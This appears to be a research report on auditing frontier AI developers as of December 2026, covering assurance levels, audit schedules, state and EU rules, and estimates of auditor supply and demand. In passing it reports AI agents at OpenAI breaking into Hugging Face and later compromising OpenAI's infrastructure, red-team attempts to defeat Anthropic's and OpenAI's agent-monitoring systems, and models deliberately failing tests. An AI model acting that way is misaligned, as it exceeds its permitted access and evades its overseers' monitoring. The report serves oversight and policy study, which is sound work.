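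The answer also depends on whose losses the formula counts. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of its new AI safety law and up to $3 million for later ones. A company that counted only the largest of these fines would value a cut of 0.1 at $300,000 and refuse to spend $550,000 on it. Lawsuits and lost customers would raise its estimate, but much of the harm from a serious failure would still fall on other people. A regulator, an insurer or another body with reason to count those people's losses too should therefore apply the rule.

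The rule matters most for catastrophic losses, but these are also the hardest to apply it to. Suppose the loss were $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of what the world produces in a year. Upgrading to AAL-2 would then be worth the cost if it cut the probability of a missed failing by one in 18 million. Nobody can distinguish a cut that small from no cut. Applied literally, the formula would put almost any developer that might conceivably cause such a loss at the highest level, so it would no longer help decide which developers need which level. There are also no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, and a sum of money is a poor measure of mass death or a permanent loss of control.

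However, the failing that leads to a catastrophe may be one that nobody knows how to test for. Auditors at both levels would then miss it, so *p*₁ would equal *p*₂ and the more expensive audit would have no benefit, however large the loss. A huge *L* therefore can't justify a deeper audit without an explanation of what that audit would find.

The rule is more useful for calculating how much an audit must reduce the probability of a catastrophe to justify its cost. SB 53 treats an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. For a loss of $1 billion, AAL-2 is worth its cost if it cuts the probability by at least about one in 1,800. Experts can discuss whether a particular audit would do that. It probably would if a developer's agents have wide permissions and an AAL-1 auditor would have seen only signed statements about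 them, but probably wouldn't if auditors examined the same system last month and the company has since changed only the system's tone.

By this test, AAL-2 would be worth the money at most of the eleven developers. The main reason to leave seven of them at AAL-1 is the shortage of qualified auditors, which the estimated prices may not reflect.

### How often should auditors look?

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check things more often the faster they change. A company's governance changes slowly, so auditors would examine it in depth once or twice a year. Governance here includes the company's safety culture, release approval procedure, incident response and general security.

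Training runs, releases and incidents call for event-triggered reviews, in which auditors check whether the safeguards were in place and whether the company made a reasonable decision. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was one such review. It used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Even without salaries, that is about the cost of an AAL-1 audit. A developer's audit budget should therefore include a reserve for unscheduled reviews.

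A deployed system's behaviour can change from one day to the next, so people cannot check it by hand. Software could send the same private set of dangerous requests to the live service every day, log changes in its configuration, and alert the auditor when the results shift. If the service refused 98 percent of these requests during the audit but 91 percent after an unannounced update, the auditor would know within a day that the original finding needed to be re-examined.

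Findings also need a way to expire. Brundage and colleagues want each certification to list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. It should also define which changes are large enough to require a new evaluation. After such a change, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until auditors had reviewed it. Holders of information-security certificates already have to maintain their controls continuously, and an aviation company must seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

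AI developers change their products much more often than airlines do, and there is no consensus on which changes count as material. Under a strict definition, a developer might make one material change a month, and if each review took six weeks, its certificate would never be current. A loose definition would let a company alter its model in many small steps without ever triggering a review.

Auditors can ease this problem by separating claims about a model from claims about a process. "This model does not give reliable help with cyberattacks" may stop being true after the next round of training, whereas "The company tests every model for help with cyberattacks before release" can stay true across many new models, as long as auditors keep sampling the releases. Claims about a process should still expire on a fixed date, perhaps after a year, because a safety team can decline gradually as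 people leave, without any single change large enough to trigger a review.

An annual audit on its own is too infrequent. If a developer released a model the week after its audit, nobody would examine that decision for almost a year. By then, at the recent pace of progress, the model would be nearly too old to count as frontier AI. The audit could still reveal bad habits, but it would come too late to affect that release.

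California already requires reporting on a better schedule. Under SB 53, large developers review their safety frameworks every year, send the state summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, and publish a report before each major release. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review. Developers report all of this themselves, but a legislature could turn it into an audit schedule by requiring an outsider to verify each document. California's governor put this idea to a group of experts in September.

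### What laws and pledges require in December 2026

| Instrument | Who is covered | Depth implied | When it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in revenue | Annual audit of compliance and internal controls; no assurance level named | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer qualifies if that is later |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want certification as verifiers | No audit required of developers | Certification by 1 January 2028 |
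| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Standards of conduct; no audit required of developers | State work due by 1 December 2027 |
| California's November recommendations | All large frontier developers | Ongoing verification with full access, close to AAL-3 | Not law |
| New York RAISE Act | Largely the same developers as in California | Self-reporting; no audit | 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | External model evaluations, roughly AAL-1 | AI Act duties since August 2025; signing is voluntary |
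| White House accord | Six signatories | An external "auditor or evaluator"; AAL-1 would do | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | AAL-2, with some AAL-3 access | Voluntary; began in October 2026 |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | OpenAI | Up to AAL-2 on narrow questions | Voluntary; agreed in November 2026 |

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publication of the report. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses the developer's internal controls for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

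This is a narrower task than judging whether the developer is safe. All three states require developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026), so a company that wrote an undemanding framework and kept to it could pass. The audit could still be fairly deep, because an auditor can't assess internal controls from signed statements alone. The framework must also cover risks from internal use of models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so the auditor would have reason to look at systems like the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

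The law won't require many audits. Its compute and revenue thresholds, as Cooley (2026) reports them, match California's. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI will probably all exceed both thresholds by 2028, which would mean about five audits a year. The first reports may not arrive until well into 2028.

California, by contrast, has passed laws about auditors before passing any law that requires a frontier audit. A draft of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them in the same round of amendments that raised the revenue threshold. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and sets up state certification for "independent verification organisations" that assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. In the bill's 2025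 version, those standards applied to audits under state statutes, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). AB 1405 may therefore have little effect on frontier audits until California passes a statute requiring them.

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and another for systems that substantially exceeded it. These tiers differ from AALs, which grade how thoroughly an auditor checks a system rather than how much the auditor demands of it. A regulator could use both, for example by requiring the leading companies to undergo an AAL-2 audit against the higher standards.

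On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to speed up the process. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations, and until 1 December 2027 to complete its first tasks under AB 1405. It also requires the agency to consult national experts on stronger laws, including whether every large developer should have designated verifiers on site.

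The agency's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent verification throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). State-licensed verifiers would carry out ongoing assessments and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Developers would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt nobody, and would have two days to report most incidents. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the burden of proof would fall on the companies. If a company could not show that it complied, a court could stop it from developing further models until it did.

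Of the government proposals in the table, this one comes closest to AAL-3. Verifiers would have a standing role, and a public body would read what they write. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report also suggests that officials consider assigning verifiers to companies. This would weaken a developer's influence over its auditor. Developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, but these reports alone would not meet AAL-3's requirement for compute accounting.

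None of these recommendations is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and by default a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Wiblin describes two faster routes. An urgency measure takes effect on signature but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. If either route made verification mandatory from spring 2027, the state might not yet have licensed any verifiers, because even the application criteria aren't due until May.

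New York's RAISE Act will add little direct demand for audits when it takes effect in January. DLA Piper finds the New York, California and Illinois laws very similar apart from Illinois's audit requirement, and Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that neither New York nor California requires an audit.

The EU relies on a voluntary code that companies can use to show compliance with the AI Act. The safety and security chapter of its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits signatories to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model above its compute threshold. These evaluations test a model, so they imply something like AAL-1. Signatories can skip the external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and still find no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they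 must allow for the extra uncertainty. A shortage of evaluators can therefore suspend the duty to use them. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

No federal statute requires frontier audits, and a bill such as the FRONTIER Act creates no work for auditors unless it passes. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a binding law that President Trump opposed would need about 40 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks that would be hard without watering down the rules.

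Most of the deep auditing under way at the end of 2026 is therefore voluntary. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for outside evaluators with very broad access inside every frontier company, but each can arrange this only at their own company. If Anthropic ended METR's access in 2027, no current American law would require it to find a replacement until the Illinois duty began in January 2028, and a yearly compliance audit would be a much weaker check. The White House accord adds promises from at most six of the eleven developers. None of these laws or pledges yet guarantees an audit of the six Chinese developers, even at AAL-1.

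## How many people can audit frontier AI developers today?

Few organisations can examine a frontier developer, and most of them are small non-profits. None covers a full audit alone. A full audit needs people who can test models, inspect security and judge how a company makes decisions. It also needs someone who can sign a formal conclusion for outsiders to rely on, which accountants call attestation. The table gives figures for the main candidates, with the date of each. A dash means the figure is missing from this count, though the organisation may well publish it.

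| Organisation | Staff | Funding | Part of an audit it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Under 50 (October 2026), of whom at least 13 recently did assessments | About $71 million in commitments (six months to August 2026) | Model testing; reviews of risk reports and monitoring; some governance |
| Apollo Research | – | – | Tests for covert behaviour by models |
| Transluce | – | – | Model behaviour; checks on a developer's own evaluations |
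| Redwood Research | – | – | Monitoring and control of AI agents |
| SecureBio | – | – | Biological and chemical risks |
| Irregular, a security company | – | $80 million (September 2025) | Tests of hacking skills; security |
| Vals AI, a for-profit start-up | About 30 (October 2026) | $40 million round (August 2026) | Capability tests on industry tasks |
| Faculty, Accenture's AI business | – | Part of a planned $1 billion or more over five years | Red-teaming; alignment and safeguard tests |
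| AVERI | – | $7.5 million (January 2026) | Audit standards; a few pilot audits |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff (2025) | £66 million a year (2025) | Model and safeguard testing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | – | – | Model testing, mainly for national security |
| UL Solutions, a product-testing company | About 15,000 in all (2024) | Listed company | Certification; product testing |
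| Four largest accounting firms | About 1.5 million in all (2025) | Client fees | Governance; internal controls; attestation |

The table lists the organisations with the most relevant experience near the top and those with the most employees at the bottom. Very few of UL's 15,000 staff or the accountants' 1.5 million have tested a frontier model, so adding up the staff column would not give the number of people who can audit frontier developers.

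### Growth in 2026

METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. It had around 35 by August 2026, and in October CNBC (2026) found fewer than 50 full-time staff listed on its website. This growth in headcount overstates the growth in capacity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that METR hired some of its existing infrastructure contractors full-time. Other recruits were operations and policy staff, including a chief operating officer.

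METR's funding has grown much faster. METR confirms in its *Updates* that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August. CNBC compares this with the $13.6 million in contributions on METR's tax filing for 2024, but donors may spread a commitment over several years. It is fairer to compare the commitments with the amount METR said it could use in 2026. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) put this at about $5 million for each of METR's three main lines of work, and donors have since promised nearly five times that total.

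Vals AI's chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC that the company grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026, the fastest growth in the table. Vals AI builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, which are useful to a bank choosing a model. This work is quite different from checking whether a developer followed its own release procedure.

The largest promise comes from Anthropic and Accenture, which expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand evaluation capacity, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Faculty will lead the work for Accenture, and Accenture also plans to work with other developers. Little of this should count as present capacity. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic's partnerships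 with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

### Is the shortage one of money or of people?

News outlets around the world have repeated that METR cannot find staff even at $503,000 a year. The story comes from a Business Insider interview with Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial site, dates it to 3 August. Barnes said METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money it needed, but that there were too few suitable people. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* attributes the salary figure to METR's job postings at the time.

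The $503,000 figure predates the interview. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a job advert posted on 10 March, gives a pay range of $285,548 to $503,116. So $503,000 is the top of the range, and nothing in these accounts shows that candidates turned down an offer at that level. In its progress report, METR attributes its recent hires to "strong interest from candidates".

These accounts are compatible if many people apply and few are good enough. According to METR's *Careers*, applicants may face a coding test, take-home work, technical interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. METR also says its base salaries compete with those of the top AI companies. At the middle of the advertised range, $71 million would pay about 180 people for a year, before benefits and computing costs. METR could therefore afford far more people than it employs.

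Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, by contrast told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". He was talking about the whole field, which has no settled way to pay evaluators without making them dependent on the companies they evaluate. Barnes is right about METR, which has generous donors, but money may well be the problem for organisations without such donors. Even well-funded organisations will be short of people in 2027, because hiring and training auditors takes time.

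### Why headcount overstates capacity

Even at METR, only some employees assess developers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, lists eleven contributors, including Barnes. Two other METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. That makes 13 named people who did assessment work in the second half of the year, and they may include some or all of the six people embedded at Anthropic. The rest of METR's staff includes managers, policy specialists and engineers who maintain its software, and the assessors spend part of their time on research.

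Their assessments are often small. The Hugging Face investigators, who included a contractor from Redwood Research, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In March, METR published the results of one employee's three-week attempt to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents. In October, it published the results of a similar test that one METR employee and one Redwood employee carried out at OpenAI. Adding up the staff on each organisation's projects would count some Redwood people twice.

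Small teams can still find important problems. The employee at Anthropic, for example, discovered several new vulnerabilities. But small teams leave most of a company unexamined. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that large banks, by contrast, have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process.

METR's work is also concentrated on two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. METR lists ten assessments of named developers from March to early November 2026. Six covered Anthropic alone, three OpenAI alone, and one covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. None covered xAI or any of the six Chinese developers.

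Confidentiality makes it harder to move people between projects. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see the work of the METR team embedded there. In November METR published a review of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that this work had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. Such restrictions protect trade secrets and probably reassure developers enough to allow deeper access, but two teams from one small organisation may have to learn about the same company independently.

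The scarcest people are those who combine technical depth with audit method. A good model tester knows how to draw out a model's capabilities. An auditor also has to choose a sample the company can't predict, trace a claim back to original records, keep working papers that another professional could check, and decide how much evidence a conclusion needs. Accountants learn these skills over years, but few of them could tell whether a model was deliberately failing a test. The technical methods aren't settled either. Anka Reuel, a Stanford evaluation researcher, told NPR that people haven't yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively.

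Government institutes have many capable testers, but they may not be able to sign an audit. The UK institute and CAISI study models to inform their governments, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. Signing an audit would instead mean stating publicly that a company's claims are true. Ministers might have to answer for that statement after an accident, and a government that wants its domestic AI industry to succeed isn't neutral. These institutes could still share methods and test results with auditors, or give a confidential second opinion.

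The US institute has itself relied on private help. In February 2025 the institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, selected the data company Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes tests of model performance in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. The work did not include inspecting a developer's decisions or security.

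### How independence rules shrink the pool

Four months after that selection, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI. Scale's testers knew as much as before, but no sensible rule would now let them audit Meta, and Meta's rivals would have good reason to deny them access to confidential systems.

Many conflicts of interest are less obvious. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but its *Featured Research* says that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided model access and tokens (the units of text for which AI companies charge) for its evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens used to investigate OpenAI are an audit expense, much like a desk in the client's office, while free tokens for METR's own research are closer to a donation. A rule that disqualified auditors for accepting either would bar the most experienced organisation in the field from auditing several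 of the developers it knows best.

Accenture has larger commercial ties. It helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to sell Claude to companies. Anthropic is also paying directly for Faculty's evaluation work, though it has said publicly that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, CNBC reports. Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators, as listed by Clubic, include having no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but the Faculty team that depends on the contract might not survive without them.

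The accounting firms have similar conflicts of interest. PwC became OpenAI's first reseller in 2024, and Deloitte agreed in 2025 to make Claude available to about 470,000 employees. Buying a developer's product creates only a weak conflict, much as an auditor may hold an account at a bank it audits, but reselling it creates a stronger one because a damaging audit could reduce the firm's own sales.

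Rules about individuals would disqualify more people. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. This protects independence, but developers employ many of the people who best understand frontier systems. Under a two-year rule, an engineer who left Anthropic today for an audit organisation could not audit Anthropic until December 2028. The engineer might also own Anthropic shares, which can be difficult to sell because the company is private. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, so a two-year rule would no longer affect her.

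Friendships are harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants' rules would probably require METR to recuse itself, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as having a conflict of interest.

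Gyges's claim goes a little too far. US rules for auditors of listed companies specifically cover partners and close relatives, and leave other relationships to a general test of whether a reasonable investor would doubt the auditor's impartiality. METR could also assign somebody without such ties. But the problem is real in a field this small. An accounting firm with thousands of partners can easily replace one who has a conflict of interest, whereas METR may have only two or three people who understand a particular system.

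Most of these conflicts apply to only one developer, so a former Google engineer can still audit OpenAI. The conflicts will cause the most difficulty at the leading companies, because they have the most former employees and commercial partners and also need the deepest audits.

### Who would qualify in Illinois?

Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor from 2028. James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company and have a commercial interest in the profession's growth, analyse the law's qualification standard in the Korea Times. By their account, auditors must work consistently with generally accepted auditing standards, the rules for how US accountants plan, gather evidence and report. Auditors must also show competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, but the law requires no licence or examination.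 A developer may not hire an auditor with whom it shares a financial interest.

| Requirement | Accounting firms | Evaluation organisations | Standards bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted auditing standards | Pass | Fail at present, because they test models and don't attest to compliance | Fail, because they write methods and don't sign audits |
| Competence in frontier safety | Fail until they hire or subcontract | Pass | Mostly fail |
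| No shared financial interest | Depends on reselling and consulting deals | Depends on payments, free tokens and shares | Probably pass, unless developers fund them |

The Malackowskis believe that accounting firms will hire the technical talent they need but find it harder to fit that talent into their audit methods. They are more critical of the evaluation organisations. Many of these have research relationships with developers, which the Malackowskis call the one arrangement the law forbids. But the rule as they describe it forbids a shared financial interest, which a large research grant from Anthropic might create but writing a paper with its researchers does not.

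UL Solutions doesn't fit neatly into any of these columns. Its business is testing and certifying products, so it is closer to being able to sign an audit than a body that only publishes standards is. It would still have to show experience with frontier safety experts.

A consortium could pass even if none of its members would pass alone. An accounting firm could plan the audit, subcontract the model testing to METR or Apollo, and sign the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend such arrangements when one organisation lacks the expertise. The lead auditor would then have to check every member for conflicts, because a single subcontractor paid by the developer could compromise the report. Forming consortia also doesn't add model testers. If five accounting firms each planned to subcontract to METR, the state would appear to have five qualified auditors, but all of them would depend on the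 same few dozen people.

### An estimate

A person counts as qualified here if they could now carry out a substantial part of a frontier AI audit under a lead auditor, after at most a short introduction to the developer. The table adds up the main groups. The METR row is based on published names and staff numbers, and the other ranges are assumptions.

| Group | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
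| METR | 13 | 35 | Named assessors in late 2026; most of its present staff |
| Seven other specialist organisations | 35 | 105 | 5 to 15 assessors each |
| Accounting and certification firms | 0 | 20 | A few experienced recruits at most |
| **Total outside government** | **48** | **160** | |
| UK and US government institutes | 40 | 90 | Under half to most of the UK's technical staff, plus a smaller US team |

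The seven specialists are Apollo, Transluce, Redwood, SecureBio, Irregular, Vals AI and Faculty. The estimate of 5 to 15 assessors at each is based on METR, which has fewer than 50 staff and at least 13 assessors. The list excludes AVERI because it intends to leave most audits to others, and Scale AI because Meta owns a stake in it.

About 50 to 160 people outside government are therefore qualified and available, at least in principle. The lower half of the range seems more likely, since several of the seven do narrow work or are only beginning to assess frontier developers. If independence rules barred between a quarter and a half of the pool from auditing a particular developer, roughly 25 to 120 people could still audit it. People in the pool also do research, build tools and advise governments. If they spent half their time on audits, the whole pool would supply the equivalent of about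 25 to 80 full-time auditors.

Far fewer people could lead an audit of a whole company, perhaps a few dozen, though this is a guess. Nobody yet appears able to cite a completed audit of this kind as proof of competence.

The biggest unknown outside METR is the number of assessors at the seven specialists. If each had 25, the upper end of the total would rise from 160 to 230. The accounting firms may also have recruited more frontier specialists than the table's estimate, and nobody has published how many evaluators hold shares in developers. The total is nearly irrelevant to the six Chinese developers, because nearly all of these people work for American or British organisations that would struggle to get access under Chinese law. Chinese laboratories and universities have people who can test models, but it is unknown how many could work independently of the developers and the state.

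## How many auditors would universal coverage need?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many auditors it would take to cover every frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues want the number of audit providers to grow "at a rapid pace", but they set no target in their main recommendations. The closest published figure comes from Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, who estimate in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) that a public body responsible for auditing advanced AI in either the US or the EU could need hundreds of employees for the task.

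*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), a longer version of the study, describes its two approaches to the question in detail. The first was to look at how many people other regulators employ to audit an industry of a given size. The second was to ask specialists how long each part of an AI audit would take. Neither method gives a number that anyone should plan around, but both help to show what the answer depends on.

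### Scaling up from other regulators

For the first method, Stein and colleagues divided the number of auditing staff at each of several US regulators by the revenue of the industry it oversees. They then multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for US generative AI revenue in 2024.

| Field | Auditing staff at the regulator | Revenue used | Staff per $1 billion | Scaled to AI in 2024 |
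|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 36 | $0.36 billion | 67 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | $63 billion | 29 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 11 | $0.81 billion | 14 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $185 billion | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | $161 billion | 0.2 | Under 30 |
| Accounting | 2 | $145 billion | Almost 0 | Under 30 |

Aviation and medical devices are the most useful comparisons, and they suggest that universal coverage would need somewhere between 100 and 900 people. In both industries, government specialists examine complicated products directly, and 70 to 90 percent of the auditing staff are technical.

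The nuclear figure is much too high because its revenue column contains what US plants spend on cybersecurity, which is a tiny part of what they earn from electricity. The ratio also doesn't follow from its inputs, since 36 staff and $0.36 billion would give 100 staff per billion dollars.

The accounting figure, by contrast, is misleadingly low. Only two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission count as auditing staff, because private firms do nearly all the auditing. A regulator's headcount is therefore a poor guide to the number of auditors in any system that relies on private auditors, as most proposals for frontier AI would.

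Revenue is also a strange basis for the calculation. If the AI industry's revenue rose tenfold to $250 billion, applying aviation's ratio would give about 7,200 government auditors, even if the same few companies earned it all from the same number of models. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that revenue may not track the demand for audits and call their figures "a first, simplistic estimate".

### Adding up the tasks

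For the second method, eleven specialists filled in a worksheet: three at AI developers, three at regulators, two at universities and three at non-profits. They estimated how many people it would take, and for how long, to audit one model or one major update. They made one set of estimates for early 2024 and another for one to three years later (about 2025 to 2027), assuming for the later set that AI had become highly dangerous by then.

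*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* reports its estimates task by task. Added together, the later estimates come to about 1 to 9 person-months for governance, 3 to 10 for the training data, 4 to 9 for cybersecurity, and 47 to 429 for evaluating the model. The total for one model is 54 to 456 person-months, or 4.5 to 38 person-years. Adding the estimates this way exaggerates the spread, because the specialists are unlikely to have erred in the same direction on every task. Even so, the low end is nearly twice the work that $1 million would buy, and $1 million is the estimated price of an AAL-2 audit of a whole company.

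Four tasks account for most of the total: red-teaming by experts in fields such as biological weapons, using specially built tools to draw out the model's hidden abilities and tendencies, studying how people interact with it, and studying its wider effects on society. The specialists thought each would need 10 to 100 people for a month. In early 2024 they put the human-interaction studies at fewer than five people for a month, so they expected these studies to become far more ambitious.

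If the worksheet's proportions were right, evaluating models would take up 86 to 94 percent of auditors' time. Accounting firms could then hire thousands of governance specialists without doing much to relieve the shortage. But the worksheet probably understates the governance work, because it covers only the paperwork for one model and not the company's decisions.

### A formula for demand

A worldwide estimate has to start from the developers and the audits they would undergo:

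people needed = Σ(*D* × *E* × *Y*) ÷ *u*

*D* is the number of developers at a given assurance level, *E* is the number of engagements each developer has per year, and *Y* is the number of auditor-years per engagement. The symbol Σ means the products for all levels are added together. *u* is the share of working time that auditors spend on engagements rather than on training, research and looking for the next contract.

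Nobody has measured *Y*, so this report infers it from the estimated price of an audit. At $400,000 per auditor-year, an AAL-1 audit priced at $300,000 to $600,000 takes 0.75 to 1.5 auditor-years, and an AAL-2 audit takes at least 2.5. The $400,000 is a round assumption, but it is reasonable given AVERI's fundraising goal, which Fortune reported as $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, or $464,000 per person per year. Using that figure would lower all the fee-based results below by 14 percent.

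Suppose that the eleven current developers each have two audits a year, with seven developers audited at AAL-1 and four at AAL-2. The AAL-1 audits take 10.5 to 21 auditor-years and the AAL-2 audits take 20, for a total of 30.5 to 41. If auditors spend 70 percent of their time on engagements, the audits require 44 to 59 auditors.

The table applies the same method to other cases, as illustrations rather than forecasts. The cases with 25 developers allow for new entrants, companies missing from the capability indexes, and companies that substantially extend someone else's open model.

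| Case | Auditor-years | People at 70 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's annual audit alone, five developers, at AAL-1 or AAL-2 prices | 4–13 | 5–18 |
| Eleven developers, two audits a year | 31–41 | 44–59 |
| The same, plus four short reviews a year at each developer | 42–52 | 59–74 |
| Eleven developers, six full audits a year | 92–123 | 131–176 |
| 25 developers (20 at AAL-1, five at AAL-2), two audits a year | 55–85 | 80–120 |
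| The same 25, six full audits a year | 165–255 | 235–365 |
| The same, but with small standing AAL-3 teams at the top five | 140–230 | 200–330 |
| The same, but with large standing AAL-3 teams at the top five | 330–420 | 470–600 |

A small AAL-3 team here means 10 auditor-years, which $4 million a year would buy, and a large one means 48. Stein and colleagues assume that gathering evidence about a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors, so 48 is enough to study one threat in each of the four kinds of risk that AVERI and its collaborators want audits to cover.

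Replacing AAL-2 audits with small AAL-3 teams reduces the number of people needed, even though AAL-3 is the higher level. Six AAL-2 audits would cost a developer at least $6 million a year, while a standing AAL-3 team would cost only $4 million. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and probably both are, because several million dollars looks too little for AAL-3 and a company that has just had a full audit doesn't need another whenever it releases a model. The case with four short reviews is more realistic than the cases with six full audits. It allows a quarter of an auditor-year for each review, roughly what METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in took.

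Developers' fees also have to pay for computing power. If half of each fee went on that, the fees for two audits a year at eleven developers would pay for only 15 to 21 auditor-years of work. Unless the computing power replaced human effort, the same price would buy a shallower audit.

Existing auditors can't cover all eleven developers twice a year while almost none of them can work in China and so few can lead an audit of a whole company. Their combined capacity, equivalent to perhaps 25 to 80 full-time people, would otherwise be just about enough.

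### What recent engagements took

OpenAI initially planned for METR's six-day Hugging Face investigation to take two days on its premises. According to METR, its three investigators returned twice, first to clarify how OpenAI had built the datasets and then to examine a fuller set of transcripts. METR published its findings four weeks after the first visit began. If all three investigators had worked full-time throughout those four weeks, they would have spent about a quarter of an auditor-year. At $400,000 per auditor-year, their time would have cost roughly $100,000, a quarter of the value of the API credits they used.

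Such a small team could handle the material only because AI agents did much of the reading. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents had posted. METR admits that it had to delegate heavily to "often-unreliable AI agents".

The scope was also narrow. The investigators didn't examine how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. They also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's separate report, which they hadn't seen before publication. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require running all the models involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for earlier examples. It might also involve removing parts of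 that data to see what changes. A quarter of an auditor-year is therefore close to the minimum for reviewing a serious incident.

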